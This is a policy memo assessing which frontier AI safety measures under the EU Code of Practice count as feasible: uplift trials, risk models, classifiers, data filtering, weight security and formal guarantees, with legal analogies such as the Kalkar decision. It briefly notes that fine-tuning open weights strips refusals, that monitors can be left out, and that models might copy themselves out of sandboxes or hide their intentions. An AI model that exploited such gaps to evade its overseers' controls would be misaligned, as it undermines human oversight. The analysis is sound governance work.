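Twelve companies published frameworks for managing severe AI risks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

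Stelling and colleagues treat this "peer ceiling" as evidence of feasibility, since one company's commitment makes it harder for its rivals to call the same commitment impractical. The ceiling also helps to distinguish measures that companies neglect from measures that are still immature. For risk governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so most companies are ignoring arrangements that a competitor has already written down. Few of the obstacles to these arrangements can be technical. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and appointing one requires no new research. For risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%, possibly because the techniques are still in development.

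But these scores cover written promises, so a framework can get credit for a measure that the company has never run. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Several companies promise to "develop" mitigations later, and for loss of control most describe open research directions. Under the feasibility test, these mitigations count as not yet existing.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring what companies do. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral has signed the Code, so at least one signatory was far behind what three others were already doing. But the grades depend partly on what companies disclose. Only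 five of the nine answered the institute's questionnaire. Mistral did not, so it may do more than its grade reflects.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they near a danger threshold. The companies' willingness has changed, but a measure that a company has carried out remains technically feasible even if the company is no longer willing to do it.

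Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Robert Trager, one of the index's seven reviewers, co-wrote the memo, as did two of the people who scored the frameworks. This overlap is no reason to distrust the scores, but they are not a fully independent check on the memo's view of the industry, and trials of particular measures are better evidence.

### Human uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results. Measure 3.2 of the Code lists such studies as an example of an evaluation method.

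In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such study yet in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants then spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

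Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean that AI hindered people) to 2.62.

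Researchers have already used the method to test commercial models with people doing laboratory work, but it may not fit a release timetable. According to the European Commission's text of Appendix 3.4, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The trial needed 39 daily sessions, nearly twice that, plus time for recruitment, ethical approval, safety training and analysis. The results came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

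A provider's claim that it lacks time seems weak, because the provider sets its own release date. The burden of delay should be weighed under proportionality. But time is also a technical limit, because the models being tested keep changing. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By the time a full trial produces results, few people may still use the model it tested.

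The trial was too small, and a larger one would make the timing worse. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On a standard calculation (a one-sided test at the 5% level), a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, or about 500 novices working in a biosafety laboratory for eight weeks.

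Providers have cheaper options. They can test a single task, such as cell culture, at which enough people succeed for a difference to be measurable. They can ask people to plan an experiment on paper, as most earlier uplift studies did, though this doesn't test the manual skill that much laboratory work depends on. Or several providers could fund a standing trial that continually adds new participants and models. They could then assess each release using recent results from its predecessor, with a safety margin for the improvement since. The industry already funds this kind of work, as the Frontier Model Forum, set up by the leading AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders.

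Laboratory uplift trials are feasible as a recurring source of evidence, but they take too long to serve as a final check in the month before launch. A standing trial that produced usable results within a few weeks would make such a check feasible.

Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard, but it turned out to be much easier. If specialists can misjudge a defined set of laboratory tasks by this much, their survey ratings of a measure described in half a sentence deserve some caution.

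### Putting numbers on risk

Signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods of risk modelling and risk estimation. The most detailed public attempt to do both with numbers is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattack, each for a different kind of attacker and target, using a procedure described in full in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies four factors:

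expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose that 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €500,000. The expected damage is €10 million a year. Now suppose that AI raises the number of groups by 10%, the attempts per group by 20%, and the chance of success from 2% to 3%. The expected damage almost doubles, to €19.8 million a year, though no single factor rose by more than half. A test of only one factor would miss much of this increase.

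In practice nobody knows the four numbers, so Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using intelligence on past attacks. They split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. The experts gave ranges, and a computer drew numbers from them repeatedly to produce a spread of possible damage. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

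The procedure can clearly be carried out, and a provider with access to security experts could repeat it, but it is much less clear that the resulting figures mean anything precise. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one of the scenarios, and they disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers. For wider coverage, AI models played the part of experts, and one human checked for implausible values. Where the two could be compared, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones and expressed less uncertainty, and the gap in predicted risk widened as the tasks grew harder. If the humans were right, the simulated experts underestimated risk most where the danger is greatest.

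The scale also has an upper limit, because a model that can do every task in the two tests gets the same score, and so the same estimated risk, as any better model. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 models were increasingly reaching the ceiling of such tests, while Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. To estimate the risk from more capable models, a provider would need harder tests and new expert estimates for those tests.

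Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, but they recommend the exercise because it forces experts to find out where they disagree. This suggests that breaking a threat into scenarios, steps and factors is feasible now, and that a provider that offers only a general impression of the danger can hardly claim to have met the state of the art in modelling. Deciding on a release by a calculated figure, such as a maximum expected damage in euros, still seems to be an emerging technique. The Code does not require it, since Measure 3.4 also accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical". The numbers would be more credible if someone published predictions for a coming year and then compared them with the attacks that took place.

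### Monitoring and the open-weight problem

Monitoring inputs and outputs is clearly feasible now. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, reads the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI released GPT-5 with real-time classifiers and takes action against the accounts of people who misuse it. Anthropic uses what it calls constitutional classifiers, trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In early 2025 its researchers reported that one version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The added computation is a real expense, but one a provider can afford.

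The reviewers for the 2026 index judged the industry's efforts against existential risk, including these classifiers, "entirely inadequate". They were judging effectiveness, so their verdict does not change the finding of feasibility.

Monitoring works because every request passes through a computer that the provider controls or can control by contract. Anthropic's rules for its more dangerous models, for example, also cover copies that run in other companies' data centres. A provider loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. It can publish a classifier with the weights, and a responsible business that hosts the model may well use it, but a person who wants help with a weapon will leave it out even if the licence requires it.

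Anyone who hosts a model can monitor its use, but a provider that has published the weights cannot make others do so. This would change if researchers found a way to make weights unusable without the monitor. Measure 5.1, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), includes staged access among its examples. A provider can host the model first, observe how people use it, and decide later whether to publish the weights, since nobody can recall them once others have copied them.

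### Filtering hazardous training data

Some safeguards stay in a model when its weights are shared. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. Filtering the training data is more thorough. The developer removes hazardous text, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous, before training begins, so the model never learns what is in it.

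O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

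The models in the experiment were small by commercial standards, which would put it at about level 5 on the readiness scale. But when OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that it had filtered their training data for hazardous biological knowledge, using filters first built for GPT-4o. Filtering therefore passes the test of having been used on a released model, although more is publicly known about how well it works on the small models.

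Filtering applies only to models that a provider has yet to train, because removing a fact from a finished model is a different and harder problem. It also removes knowledge without removing the ability to use it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still work with dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. A very capable model might also piece together the missing facts from harmless ones. If experiments showed that larger models routinely do this, filtering would remain feasible but might no longer be worth the effort.

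### Protecting the weights from theft

Everything hosting makes possible depends on nobody stealing the weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker. The first level stops amateurs. The third stops a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend. The fifth is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which might involve a thousand experts, several years and $1 billion.

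The Code's glossary describes "non-state external threats" in almost the same words as RAND's third class, but uses euros instead of dollars. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory's security goal must cover these attackers, insiders and any others the signatory should expect. The explicit minimum is therefore roughly RAND's third level. Most of what the Code lists for reaching it is ordinary good security: encrypted storage, a register of every copy, multi-factor authentication, background checks and restricted access to data centres. Banks and cloud companies already do these things, so there is little doubt that they are feasible.

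Confidential computing is less routine. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine could then copy them. A chip with confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read, and it issues a signed statement of which software is running there. Nvidia built this into its H100 processors, and Microsoft has rented out machines that use it since 2024, so providers can buy the technology. Running a leading model this way across many thousands of chips is harder, and a provider whose chips lack the feature would have to replace them. Appendix 4.2 accordingly calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", and Measure 6.2 allows a substitute that achieves the same objective. Confidential computing is feasible for providers with suitable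 hardware. If one of them served its main model entirely this way and published the effect on speed, the others would have few grounds to object.

RAND's fifth level, by contrast, included several requirements that still needed years of work when the report came out. Among them were completely isolated networks for research and training, special hardware that holds the weights and only lets users query the model, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, which gives the defenders a good chance of noticing. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, so a single component can be feasible well before the whole level is.

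The fifth level, as a complete system, is an emerging technique. RAND's assessment dates from 2024 and parts of it may be out of date, but new hardware and isolated data centres take longer to build than new software. This classification would change if a working installation withstood an attack by a team with the skills of a national intelligence service. Only a government could supply such a team.

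None of this applies to models whose weights are public. The Code's security commitment ends when a provider publishes the weights, and it does not cover models less capable than one anyone can download.

### Guarantees about behaviour

The examples in Measure 5.1 also include "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. Being listed does not prove that a technique is feasible. The last item is "other emerging safety mitigations", and the word "other" suggests that the drafters considered some of the earlier items emerging too.

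Strong guarantees do exist for ordinary software. In formal verification, an engineer states in mathematical language what a program must or must not do, then writes a proof that the program complies for every permitted input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Such proofs can take a lot of work, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. It shows that seL4's code does what its specification requires, which rules out memory errors such as writing data outside the space set aside for it.

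Nobody has specified safe behaviour for an AI model as exactly as "no memory error" can be specified. A proof requires a precise statement of the property to be proved, however much labour goes into it. "Gives no useful help to someone making a weapon" has no precise definition, because whether an answer helps depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next.

Testing can't guarantee that a model is safe either. If a provider runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, it would need about three million tests with no failures. That is practical if a machine can grade the answers, but the result holds only for requests like those in the tests. Attackers search for unusual requests that make the model fail, and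 they can reuse any they find.

A general guarantee of safe behaviour is therefore aspirational, and it fails the first question because it is a goal without a defined technique. Narrower guarantees may do better. A provider could try to prove facts about the software around a model, such as that the sandbox where it runs code has no route to the internet. The seL4 proof makes this look realistic for small, well-specified components, and Appendix 4.4 already requires sandboxes to protect against a model copying itself out. A sandbox proven secure in this way would limit what the model can reach, whatever it tries to do. For the verdict on behaviour itself to change, researchers would have to define one harmful behaviour precisely enough for a proof, then prove that a model people use does not exhibit it.

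The verdicts below are as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Best demonstration | Who could adopt it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI's external testing, as the Future of Life Institute describes it | Any provider that can find qualified evaluators | Feasible |
| Laboratory uplift trials | Hong and colleagues: 153 novices, eight weeks | Any provider, through a specialist laboratory | Feasible as recurring evidence; too slow as a final check before launch |
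| Quantitative risk models | Murray and colleagues: nine cyberattack scenarios | Any provider with access to security experts | Scenario modelling feasible; release decisions based on exact figures emerging |
| Input and output monitoring | Classifiers on OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models | Whoever hosts the model | Feasible when hosted; unenforceable once weights are public |
| Filtering training data | O'Brien and colleagues' small models; OpenAI's gpt-oss | Any provider, for models not yet trained | Feasible |
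| Confidential computing | Commercial cloud machines with Nvidia chips | Providers with suitable chips | Feasible, though harder across a whole fleet |
| RAND's fifth security level | Separate components, such as Anthropic's limits on outgoing data | No provider yet, as a complete system | Emerging |
| Proofs about surrounding software | The proof for seL4, an operating system's core | Providers with small, well-specified components | Feasible for those components |
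| Guarantees about a model's behaviour | None for a commercial model | Nobody yet | Aspirational |

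## What follows when no adequate measure exists

Some of the measures that would reduce systemic risk the most do not yet exist. Nobody can guarantee how an AI model will behave, and no company has a complete security system of the kind RAND designed to stop the most capable states. A provider whose model needs such a measure might reason that, because the measure is unavailable, the Code asks nothing more of it. The argument has four steps:

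1. No available measure would bring the model's systemic risk down to an acceptable level.
2. A provider has no duty to use an unavailable measure.
3. A provider that has used every available measure has therefore met its duty to use the state of the art.
4. A provider that has met that duty may release its model.

Step 1 is often false, even when the provider believes it. The provider may mean only that no measure would work with the release it has planned. Restricting a model to vetted users, or hosting it instead of publishing its weights, requires little new engineering, so a provider has to rule out these options before asserting step 1. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the availability test.

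The argument fails at step 4. Under Measure 4.2, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Hard work on safeguards does not satisfy this condition if the remaining risk is still too high. Feasibility limits what a provider must do, but it does not lift this restriction, because the provider can always comply by not releasing the model.

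Measure 4.2 covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, and the glossary's definition of use includes use by the provider itself. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by using a dangerous model only internally. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

Measure 4.1 governs how a provider decides what level of risk is acceptable. The provider defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks the Code names, which include cyber offence. The provider's Framework describes in advance which mitigations each tier would need. The provider must leave a safety margin when applying its criteria, because the model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed some of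 its abilities, or users may get round the safeguards.

A provider that has not signed the Code has made no such commitment. Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not expressly require it to stop. The Commission might have to order it to stop.

### A model with every safeguard in place

Provider D, an invented company, has a model that can break into a power company's network with little expert help. Under its Framework, D may sell a model in this tier only if it expects the model to contribute to at most one successful attack every two years, or 0.5 a year.

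D estimates that 400 people a year would try to use a public version for such an attack. Its classifiers would stop 95% of them, and its account checks would stop half of the rest, leaving ten. If one in ten succeeds, the model contributes to one attack a year. D doubles this to two as a safety margin, which is four times its limit, although D has installed every safeguard that passes the availability test.

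D may not release the model to the public. Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add mitigations, and then assess the risk again from the beginning. D compares four kinds of release:

| Release | Attempts a year | Attempts that get past the safeguards | Successful attacks | With safety margin | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published for download | 400 | 400 | 40 | 80 | No |
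| Hosted, open to the public | 400 | 10 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Hosted, vetted security firms only | 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Hosted, open to the public, with a new monitor that stops 80% of the remaining attempts | 400 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |

D can sell the model to vetted firms now. The last option requires a monitor that nobody has built, so D has a commercial reason to build one. If even the vetted release had exceeded the limit, D would have had to keep the model off the market. If the danger had been that the model might escape D's control, D might have had to stop using it internally too.

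Real estimates would be much less certain than these, and the safety margin would matter more. But the result does not depend on precise figures. It is the same for a provider that rates the remaining risk as "high" under a Framework that accepts only "moderate".

### When nobody qualified can test the model

Appendix 3.5 applies similar logic when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider is excused from outside testing only if its search failed and it had promptly notified the evaluators it identified. A provider that begins its search a week before launch would not qualify. Evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

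A provider that does qualify must still account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose Provider E has the same limit as D and estimates from its own tests that there would be 0.3 successful attacks a year. If an outside evaluator confirmed its work, E would multiply the estimate by 1.5 and get 0.45, which is within the limit. Without one, E chooses to double the estimate to 0.6, which is above the limit, so it cannot release the model as planned even though it has done nothing wrong.

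The Code does not say how much wider the margin should be, and a provider could add only a token amount. However, the provider has to describe the margin in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask why the provider added so little when there was no outside check.

The same reasoning should apply to other missing measures. If there is no reliable test of whether a model hides its intentions, a provider does not have to run one, but it knows less about its model. Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to reflect the limitations of the provider's assessments, whatever causes them.

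### The Kalkar decision

German law treated the limits of technology and permission to proceed as separate questions long before the Code did. In 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued, and the dispute reached the Federal Constitutional Court as *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back safety as knowledge advanced.

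In doing so, it distinguished three levels of technical standard:

- **Generally accepted rules of technology.** Authorities ask what most practitioners accept. This is fairly easy to establish, but it lags behind new developments.
- **State of the art** (*Stand der Technik*). A technique does not need general acceptance. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, adds that trials must have shown it to be suitable for practical use.
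- **State of science and technology.** Authorities must consider the latest scientific knowledge. According to Marburger, this includes the findings of outsiders, but not untested theories.

*Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion published by the Swiss environment office (BAFU), finds the same three types of clause in EU and Swiss law. It describes the middle level as techniques that companies can use in practice on economically reasonable terms, which is close to the memo's idea of availability.

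Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that the top level requires attention to the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not the resulting protection is technically feasible and available. For nuclear plants, the Court held that the authority must refuse the licence if a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it. KAN, a German body for workplace safety in standards, cites the same decision in *Standardization and the state of the art* to support defining the top level by what is technically feasible at present, which is nearly the opposite of the Court's position.

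The Court allowed an authority to license a plant even if it cannot exclude an accident with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the graver the kind of harm, the lower it must be.

In the German scheme, "state of the art" is the middle level, which requires measures to be practically suitable. The Kalkar decision therefore does not show that the state of the art includes infeasible measures. It supports having a second rule, like Measure 4.2, that applies when the available techniques are not enough.

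Some safety laws, such as the EU's Machinery Directive, have no second rule. The state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet all of the Directive's safety objectives, in which case the manufacturer must only approach them as far as possible. Under the official guide to the Directive, quoted by KAN, manufacturers need not adopt solutions still in development. Something close to the four-step argument therefore works for machinery, but Measure 4.2 has no equivalent exception.

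### American rules that force new technology

Some American laws require results that existing technology cannot deliver, so that industry will develop something better. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), an electricity company argued that it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. The Supreme Court held that the EPA could not consider this argument when deciding whether to approve the state's plan. Congress had intended the Clean Air Act to make companies develop controls that might appear infeasible at the time.

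Car emissions limits are a well-known example. In 1970 Congress required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. Manufacturers could ask for one extra year if the technology was not available, but the EPA refused their request. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA for reconsideration. It reasoned that wrongly refusing the extra year would do more harm than wrongly granting it, because a refusal could seriously damage a major industry.

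The EPA then granted the one-year delay but set interim limits, and manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 cars sold in the United States. The rule produced the technology, but Congress postponed the full reductions further, and new cars generally achieved them in the early 1980s, several years late.

The Code pressures providers differently. It sets no deadline for inventing a safeguard, but a provider earns nothing from a model it has to hold back. The appeals court's comparison of errors also leads to a different result for AI. Stopping a new model leaves the previous one on sale, whereas stopping the 1975 cars could have left manufacturers with little to sell. A mistaken release may also be permanent if it includes the weights.

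### Whether the duty to stop amounts to a ban

Marburger's main objection to the Kalkar decision is that, read literally, it sets no limit on precaution. Engineers can never rule out an accident, and they can make almost any plant a little safer if cost does not matter. He argues that demanding zero risk would amount to banning technology, and that doing without a technology also carries risks, such as an energy shortage. An AI provider could make a similar case for a model that finds software flaws before criminals do.

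The objection is a good one against a zero-risk rule, but Measure 4.2 requires only that risk be acceptable. Marburger himself would require no further precaution once an accident is sufficiently improbable and more protection would take far more effort than it is worth. A provider can make that kind of argument when it justifies its criteria. Marburger disputes how much safety the law requires, but he accepts that the state may not permit new technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable.

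Germany's experience does not suggest that the rule worked as a ban. Authorities issued the first permits for three more reactors in 1982, and all three ran until 2023. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the mid-1980s, but the state government withheld its operating licence and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991. Politics and cost contributed to that outcome, so it is weak evidence about the legal standard.

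### Who decides what is acceptable

A more serious objection is that providers set their own criteria. At Kalkar, a public authority decided whether the precautions were sufficient. But under the Code, Provider D could raise its limit from 0.5 attacks a year to two and release the model to everyone. A more careful company could achieve the same result earlier by listing for each tier only mitigations it already knows it can supply, so that it never finds a necessary measure unavailable.

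Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that judgements of acceptable risk for high-risk AI systems inevitably involve values, so regulators and the people affected should have a say in them. The Code gives outsiders only a limited role. A provider must state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it can apparently answer that they do not.

Providers must still justify, under Measure 4.1, how their criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. The criteria are also part of the Framework, which must be state-of-the-art, so the AI Office could object to a limit far more lenient than current research supports. If D raised its limit, it would have to explain the change in a dated changelog and give the Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it. D's Model Report would also have to state the foreseeable conditions under which its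 justification would no longer hold.

These rules make a convenient change of criteria visible, but they do not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. If D defended its new limit with a plausible argument, the AI Office would have to show why the argument was inadequate. Its task would be easier if D had kept the old limit and claimed that the missing monitor was unavailable, because D's own Framework would then rule out the public release.

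## Whether a measure known to only one provider is available

Suppose Provider D builds the monitor it was missing. The monitor stops 80% of the attacks that get past D's other safeguards, so D may now sell its model to the public. D tells nobody how the monitor works. Provider F has an equally capable model, the same limit on risk and all of D's other safeguards, but its engineers don't know how to build such a monitor. The monitor is feasible, but F cannot adopt it, which is why availability also requires disclosure.

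The case for leaving D's monitor out of the common standard rests on three premises:

1. The duty to meet the state of the art binds every provider of a model with systemic risk.
2. Nobody can have a duty to use a method that they can neither learn nor develop.
3. Other providers cannot learn a method that its owner keeps wholly secret.

If the argument held, a secret method could not set the standard for anyone except its owner. But the argument shows only that F cannot learn the method from D, and F might still develop it independently.

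### How far the premises hold

The duty applies to all providers for evaluation methods, and for signatories it will often also cover safeguards such as D's monitor. The glossary defines "the forefront" without mentioning any particular provider's position. It therefore gives little support to the argument that this common duty may have different content for each company, so that the monitor is state of the art for D but not for F.

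The premise that nobody is required to use what they can neither learn nor develop seems hard to deny. The American car emissions rules are consistent with it. They required results that existing technology could not deliver, but they let manufacturers reach those results in any way they could and did not demand a device that a competitor was hiding. The premise needs a condition about effort, because otherwise a provider could protect itself by staying ignorant. Under Measure 3.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, signatories gather information relevant to each systemic risk through means such as literature reviews and expert interviews. F can hardly claim not to know of a method that an ordinary search would have found.

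The premise about secrecy is the weakest, because a competitor may obtain a method in other ways, such as by rediscovering it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA, which the agency kept secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the same method independently in 1977. EU trade secrets law protects an owner against theft and breach of confidence, but it allows independent discovery. F may even have an advantage that Rivest and his colleagues lacked, because if it hears that D has a working monitor, it knows that the problem has a solution.

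A company can also use a product without knowing how to make it. Providers that buy Nvidia's chips for confidential computing do not need the circuit designs. Similarly, EU pollution law requires only that a technique be reasonably accessible to the operator. If a vendor sold D's monitor as a sealed product, F could adopt it while the design stayed secret.

D could also license the monitor. If it asked €3 million a year, the monitor would be available to F, and the price would be considered under proportionality. But once a regulator expects every provider to have the monitor, D can charge almost anything. Standards bodies for mobile phones have long faced this problem with patents, so they ask the owner of an essential patent to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms before they write the technology into a standard. The AI Office could ask for a similar promise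 before it recognised a method that only one company could supply.

The argument therefore holds only for secret methods that a competent provider could not buy, license or work out for itself in the time allowed. The more time a provider has, the fewer such methods there are, so a finding that a secret method is unavailable should expire after a while.

### What counts as accessible knowledge

EU judges have considered a similar question in product liability law. Since 1985, this law has made producers liable for damage from defective products even when they were not at fault. A producer has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The United Kingdom worded this defence differently, referring to what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The European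 Commission sued, arguing that the British wording turned liability without fault into liability for negligence.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. This includes the most advanced research from any industry, even if the producer had not read it. The court left national courts to settle the difficulties that the accessibility requirement would raise. It dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the defence.

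Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had illustrated the point with two studies of the same defect. A researcher at an American university publishes one in English in an international journal, and an academic in Manchuria publishes the other in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing the Manchurian study, and thought courts should consider the real opportunities for information to circulate. He also accepted that a single isolated opinion among scientists can make a risk foreseeable. On this view, accessibility doesn't depend on how many people know a method, so one that a single researcher has published may be accessible, while one that a thousand employees know in confidence is not.

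The English High Court discussed the example in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a claim by patients who had received blood infected with hepatitis C. The judge, Michael Burton, pointed out that Manchuria would be a bad example if the region were renowned for the product in question. He suggested that the exception might better fit unpublished research kept within a company's own laboratory. D's monitor matches that description almost exactly. The remark does not bind later courts, because the decision did not depend on it.

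Obscure publication is a weaker excuse for missing a finding now than it was in 1997. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, anyone can find a Chinese journal in seconds and machine-translate it, and the harder task is to pick out the valid findings. A search for measles and encephalitis would have returned a few hundred papers in 2000 and many tens of thousands by the time of the commentary. AI providers have a similar problem with the volume of safety research, and an official list of recognised measures would help them. But F cannot use a list or a search engine to get research that D has kept internal.

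The EU has since replaced the 1985 rules with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 11(1)(e), the defence depends on the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". The article omits the word "accessible", but recital 52, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, refers to the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, as opposed to what the company actually knew. The directive therefore keeps the Court's reading, though less prominently.

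Under the new defence, the period in which the manufacturer controls the product also counts, for example because it can supply updates. A software company that can still update its product may therefore have to keep up with knowledge that becomes accessible after launch. Under Article 7(3), however, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so D's better-protected model would not by itself make F's model defective.

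Product liability is an imperfect guide to availability, because a warning requires less information than a safeguard. One sentence in a journal may be enough to tell a manufacturer that its product is dangerous, and the manufacturer can then stop selling it, but F could not build D's monitor from a one-sentence description. Knowledge of a safeguard is accessible only if it is detailed enough for a competent provider to act on.

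### Whether the owner must use its own method

F is excused because it cannot obtain the method. D already has the method, so that reason does not justify D in switching the monitor off, even if the monitor is not part of the common standard. A similar argument in product liability would let a manufacturer hide evidence of a defect in its own files and then plead that nobody else could have found it, which the legislators can hardly have meant to allow.

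In any case, Measure 4.2 of the Code allows D to sell the model to the public only while the monitor is running, because without the monitor the model's estimated risk is four times D's limit.

The owner's duty is less obvious for evaluation methods, where the Code requires "at least" the state of the art. Suppose D's engineers discover a better way of drawing out a model's hacking skills. D's new model solves 30% of the tasks in a test with the usual method and 55% with the new one. D's Framework requires stronger safeguards above 50%. If the new method is not yet state of the art because it is secret, D could apparently rely on the usual method and the lower score.

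Measure 7.3 prevents this, because D's Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, including the 55%. D could avoid a second such result by not using the new method on its next model. But it would still know that the usual method badly understates what its models can do. Its safety margin must allow for that error, so D would have to assume a score close to the one the new method would have produced.

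### The incentive to conceal

Excluding secret methods is fair to F, but it rewards D for secrecy. While the monitor remains secret, D can sell to the public a model that F can offer only to vetted firms. If D published the design, F would soon catch up. D has a different reason to hide its evaluation method, which could become the state of the art once published. Several companies, including D, might then find that their models needed more expensive safeguards.

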